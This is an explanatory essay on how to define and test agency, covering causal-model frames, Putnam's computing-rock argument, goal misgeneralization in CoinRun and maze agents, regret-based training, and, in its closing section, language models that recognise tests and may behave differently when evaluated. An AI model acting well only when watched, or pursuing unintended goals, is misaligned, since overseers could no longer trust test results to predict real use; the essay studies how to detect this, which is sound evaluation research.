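With all three variables, the algorithms identify a designer who chooses a blueprint to get correct readings. If people started measuring temperature on a different scale and the designer knew, the designer would change the blueprint.

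If the model omits the blueprint, the same change of scale appears to affect the thermometer directly, because the factory would produce a different one. The algorithms therefore label the thermometer as a decision, which sounds odd but reflects somebody's decision to make that kind of thermometer. If the model omits whether the reading is correct, the designer seems to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake.

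Kenton and colleagues say that these results do not contradict each other. In general, if a model leaves out a variable that an agent ultimately cares about, the algorithms will label that variable's direct causes as utilities. If the model leaves out a decision, they will label the decision's direct effects as decisions. A model that contained only the thermometer would have no agent at all, since there would be nothing else for the thermometer to respond to.

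### The comparison with velocity

Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forwards at 5 kilometres an hour through a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. This doesn't make her velocity unreal or a matter of opinion. Physicists agree on what a frame is and have a rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another. Some facts are also the same in both frames. For example, she is moving 5 kilometres an hour faster than a seated passenger.

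Agency resembles velocity in some of these ways. Anyone who has the thermometer model with all three variables can work out which labels the smaller models produce. But the conversion works in only one direction, because someone who has never heard of the blueprint can't recover it from the smaller model. There is also no rule for converting between different ideas of what makes a goal meaningful. And there is no agreed list of permissible frames, so people could choose a frame to get the verdict they want. A manufacturer could deny that its robot was an agent by drawing the boundary around the robot's motors.

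Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable. A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. These guidelines rule out badly constructed models, but all three thermometer models could satisfy them.

It also helps to check whether a verdict stays the same when the frame changes. The plumber remains an agent whether or not the boundary includes her tools, and whether the observer's model has ten variables or a hundred. The rock counts as an agent only in frames that allow goals like staying put. This contrast is the closest analogue in agency to the difference in speed between the two passengers. A verdict that depends on the frame is therefore acceptable, provided people state the frame before they see the results.

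### A tree, a corpse and a sleeper

If agency is defined by how a system would respond to changed circumstances, everything is an agent unless the definition limits which changes are allowed. Suppose a pipe is leaking in a garden where there is a tree, a corpse and a sleeping plumber. None of them does anything about the leak, but the plumber would mend the pipe if somebody woke her, so one might call her the only agent. If any change is allowed, however, the others might mend it too. Sufficiently advanced medicine might revive the corpse, and somebody who could rearrange atoms at will could turn the tree into a plumber.

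A natural limit is to vary only what crosses the boundary into the system. A shout is an input, whereas rearranging the tree's atoms replaces the tree with something else. This limit still allows large changes to the system, because inputs can change it. The shout wakes the plumber by changing the state of her brain, and thirty years of food and teaching can turn a baby into a plumber. Since a policy covers every possible history, the baby's policy includes histories in which it grows up and fixes pipes. A more extreme case is a computer without any software, whose possible inputs include every program that fits in its memory. It plays chess in some histories and controls a robot plumber in others.

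Another criterion could be how much information the input has to supply. Shouting "Leak!" takes five characters, or 40 bits at eight bits per character, and the plumber works out what to do. A one-megabyte program contains 8 million bits and accounts for most of what the computer then does well. Turning the tree into a plumber would require a description of an entire plumber, which would work just as well on any other heap of suitable atoms, so the result would reveal almost nothing about the tree. As a rough test, an intervention is poor evidence that something is an agent if it would have turned nearly anything else into one.

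The test doesn't draw a sharp line between agents and non-agents. An apprenticeship supplies a great deal of information, but a tree couldn't learn from it, so a baby has something that a tree lacks. Most people would call this a capacity to become an agent. Whether it is already agency depends on how long a history the observer is willing to consider.

The range of inputs can also be too narrow. An observer who considered only undisturbed nights would find no difference between the sleeper and the corpse. But the range should not include everything that would stop the plumber from working, such as an anaesthetic.

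The right range of inputs depends on what somebody wants to predict. A householder may care only about tonight's leaks, while the developer of an AI system needs to know about every situation it could plausibly meet after release. Both can call a system an agent, but they should state the range of inputs they mean.

### Rocks and walls that compute

A similar problem arises if observers may describe a system's states however they like. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program that moves through a series of states without receiving inputs. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If this were true of all programs, a rock would run the same program as a robot plumber, and examining a system's insides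 would not help distinguish agents from rocks.

Putnam's method is easy to illustrate with a program that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is always warming, cooling or wearing away, so its exact physical state is different at each moment. An observer can record four of these states and label them afterwards:

| Moment | Physical state of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | A |
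| 2 | p₂ | B |
| 3 | p₃ | A |
| 4 | p₄ | B |

If A means "p₁ or p₃" and B means "p₂ or p₄", the rock has gone through the states A, B, A, B, as the program requires. The same method works for any other sequence.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states had it started in a different one or received different inputs. The four labels cover only the states the rock actually went through, so if a cat had sat on the rock before the second moment, the rock would have been in some warmer state that has no label.

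Chalmers also found that this requirement isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a reliable clock and something like a dial with many settings. An observer can label every combination of time and setting so that the object would have gone through the right states from any starting point. The object then satisfies the requirement for any program without inputs. An observer can do something similar for a program with inputs if the object gives the right outputs and records every input it receives. The observer labels each record with the state the program would be in.

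Chalmers therefore added a structural requirement. A program's state usually has several parts, and separate parts of the object must correspond to them and affect one another in the right way. Requiring the right counterfactuals excludes the rock, but the structural requirement is needed to distinguish Block's conversation machine from a system that works out the same replies.

A definition of agency based on responses needs an account of inputs and outputs, though not of internal states. If observers could label outputs as they pleased, they could say that a rock at one temperature is "fitting a large plug" and at another is "leaving the pipe alone". With a separate label for each history, they could make the rock's policy match the plumber's. But all the information about plumbing would be in the labels, and the rock would only supply different temperatures to attach them to. To prevent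 this, an observer should decide in advance what counts as each output, using a rule that does not get longer as the number of histories grows. Observers can also check the pipe, since water keeps running through it however they label the rock's temperature.

### Moving the coin

Even with a fixed boundary and range, an experimenter can test only some of the inputs. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a well-known experiment on this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any.

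During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of each level, next to a wall. The agent practised for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and learned to reach the end reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

In all the training levels, getting the coin and moving right required the same behaviour. Moving the coin was enough to tell the two goals apart, while testing the agent on another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have been, however varied the enemies and obstacles were.

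It did not separate moving right from reaching the wall, so the researchers also let the agent pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times that it got there. The table shows what each goal would lead an observer to expect:

| Supposed goal | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Wall lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
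| Reach the wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes through the wall |

Only the last row matches what the agent did. Other goals would still fit, such as getting as far as possible from the starting point. To rule that out, one could start the agent in the middle of a level and see whether it ever went left.

The agent had an actor and a critic, like the system that Kenton and colleagues analysed. The critic assigned its highest value to being next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The actor still moved past the wall. An observer who drew the system's boundary around the critic would therefore have identified a different goal than an observer who watched the character move.

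Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. They make the definition precise using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices, and they tested it on paths through a grid. Paths that led competently to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 7 per cent for paths that mostly wandered at random after a change of starting point. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the result checks their definition and doesn't measure the agent that played CoinRun. But it shows how a system can fail its designers' test and still count as an agent.

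### Success by accident

A success rate alone could have made it look as if the agent wanted the coin at least some of the time. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A policy that only moved right, choosing at random whether to go up or down as well, got it in 55.50 per cent of levels, because the coin was often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

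Their own method let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without rewards, and it came up with two possible goals, corresponding to getting the coin and going right. After a person chose between them, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. This is a promising way to use a small amount of human judgement, but the algorithm is proprietary and the researchers tested it on only one game.

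### How much variety is enough

A little variety in training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. Their agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level, including where it had never seen one during training.

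Later results were less encouraging. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained simulated mice in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, so a mouse could do well by always going to the corner. With ordinary training, the mice learned to seek the cheese only when about 10 per cent of the levels separated the two goals by putting the cheese elsewhere. A maze with keys and chests also required about 10 per cent, while about 1 per cent was enough in a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish.

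They explain this with a theorem. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent of levels have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse.

Random tests have the same weakness as random training. If one level in 100,000 would reveal the wrong goal, a set of 1,000 random levels has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one.

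A better method is to search for levels where a policy falls far short of the best possible result. This shortfall is called *regret*. If a mouse always goes to the corner, a program that searches for high regret will keep putting the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training nearly minimises the worst regret, the policy will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

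Real searches are less reliable. The most advanced version tested held up well in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible result for each level. When it had to estimate that result in the maze with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. The guarantee also covers only levels that the search can produce. A search that can move the cheese but never the walls will not find a policy that depends on the walls.

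### Predicting the untested responses

Tests would be more informative if a system's responses to some inputs predicted its responses to others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such patterns in 108 small agents. They trained each agent to go to an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with another object as the goal. Finally, they gave every agent a choice between two objects, testing 276 different pairs 100 times each.

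Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested whether they could instead give each object a score, with the probability of choosing object A over object B equal to

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, if A scores one point more than B and B scores one point more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs. With those scores, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

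This is good evidence that the untested entries in a policy are not completely independent. For each agent, 24 scores summarise most of the information about 276 pairs. But the prediction was wrong for about one pair in ten, and the agents and their mazes were very simple.

Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. An observer who knew only an agent's latest training would therefore make worse predictions than one who knew its whole history.

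A pattern found in one kind of agent may not hold in another. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent they trained to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

### Subjects that recognise a test

Predicting from a sample requires assuming that the system would respond similarly to similar inputs outside the sample. If a system passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, an experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of those situations. But this calculation does not apply if the system can tell when it is being tested, because all the tests then share a feature that the other situations lack.

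A plumber who works carefully only when an inspector is watching still has a single policy, a mapping from inputs to actions in which the inspector's presence is one of the inputs. Each inspection shows more of how she works when watched, but none can show how she works alone. The proposal for the Intentional Agency Experiment concedes that a subject like this breaks the model, and more rounds would not fix it.

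Language models can often recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

Asking a model whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test, but doesn't establish that it behaves differently in tests when nobody asks. An experimenter can check this by keeping the task the same and adding or removing signs of a test. If the behaviour changes, the earlier results are a poor guide to real use. If it doesn't, the signs may not affect the model, or it may be responding to others that the experimenter hasn't noticed.

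A change in behaviour would not by itself show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. It might have learned during training to answer exam questions in a certain style, just as one of Déletang and colleagues' maze programs had learned to follow the floor. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter could change what the model believes will happen after the test. If the model believes nobody will use the result, it should stop behaving well if it was doing so only to pass, but carry on if it has only learned a style. Kenton and colleagues propose the same test for agents in general. As with the other tests here, the model might recognise that it is being tested.
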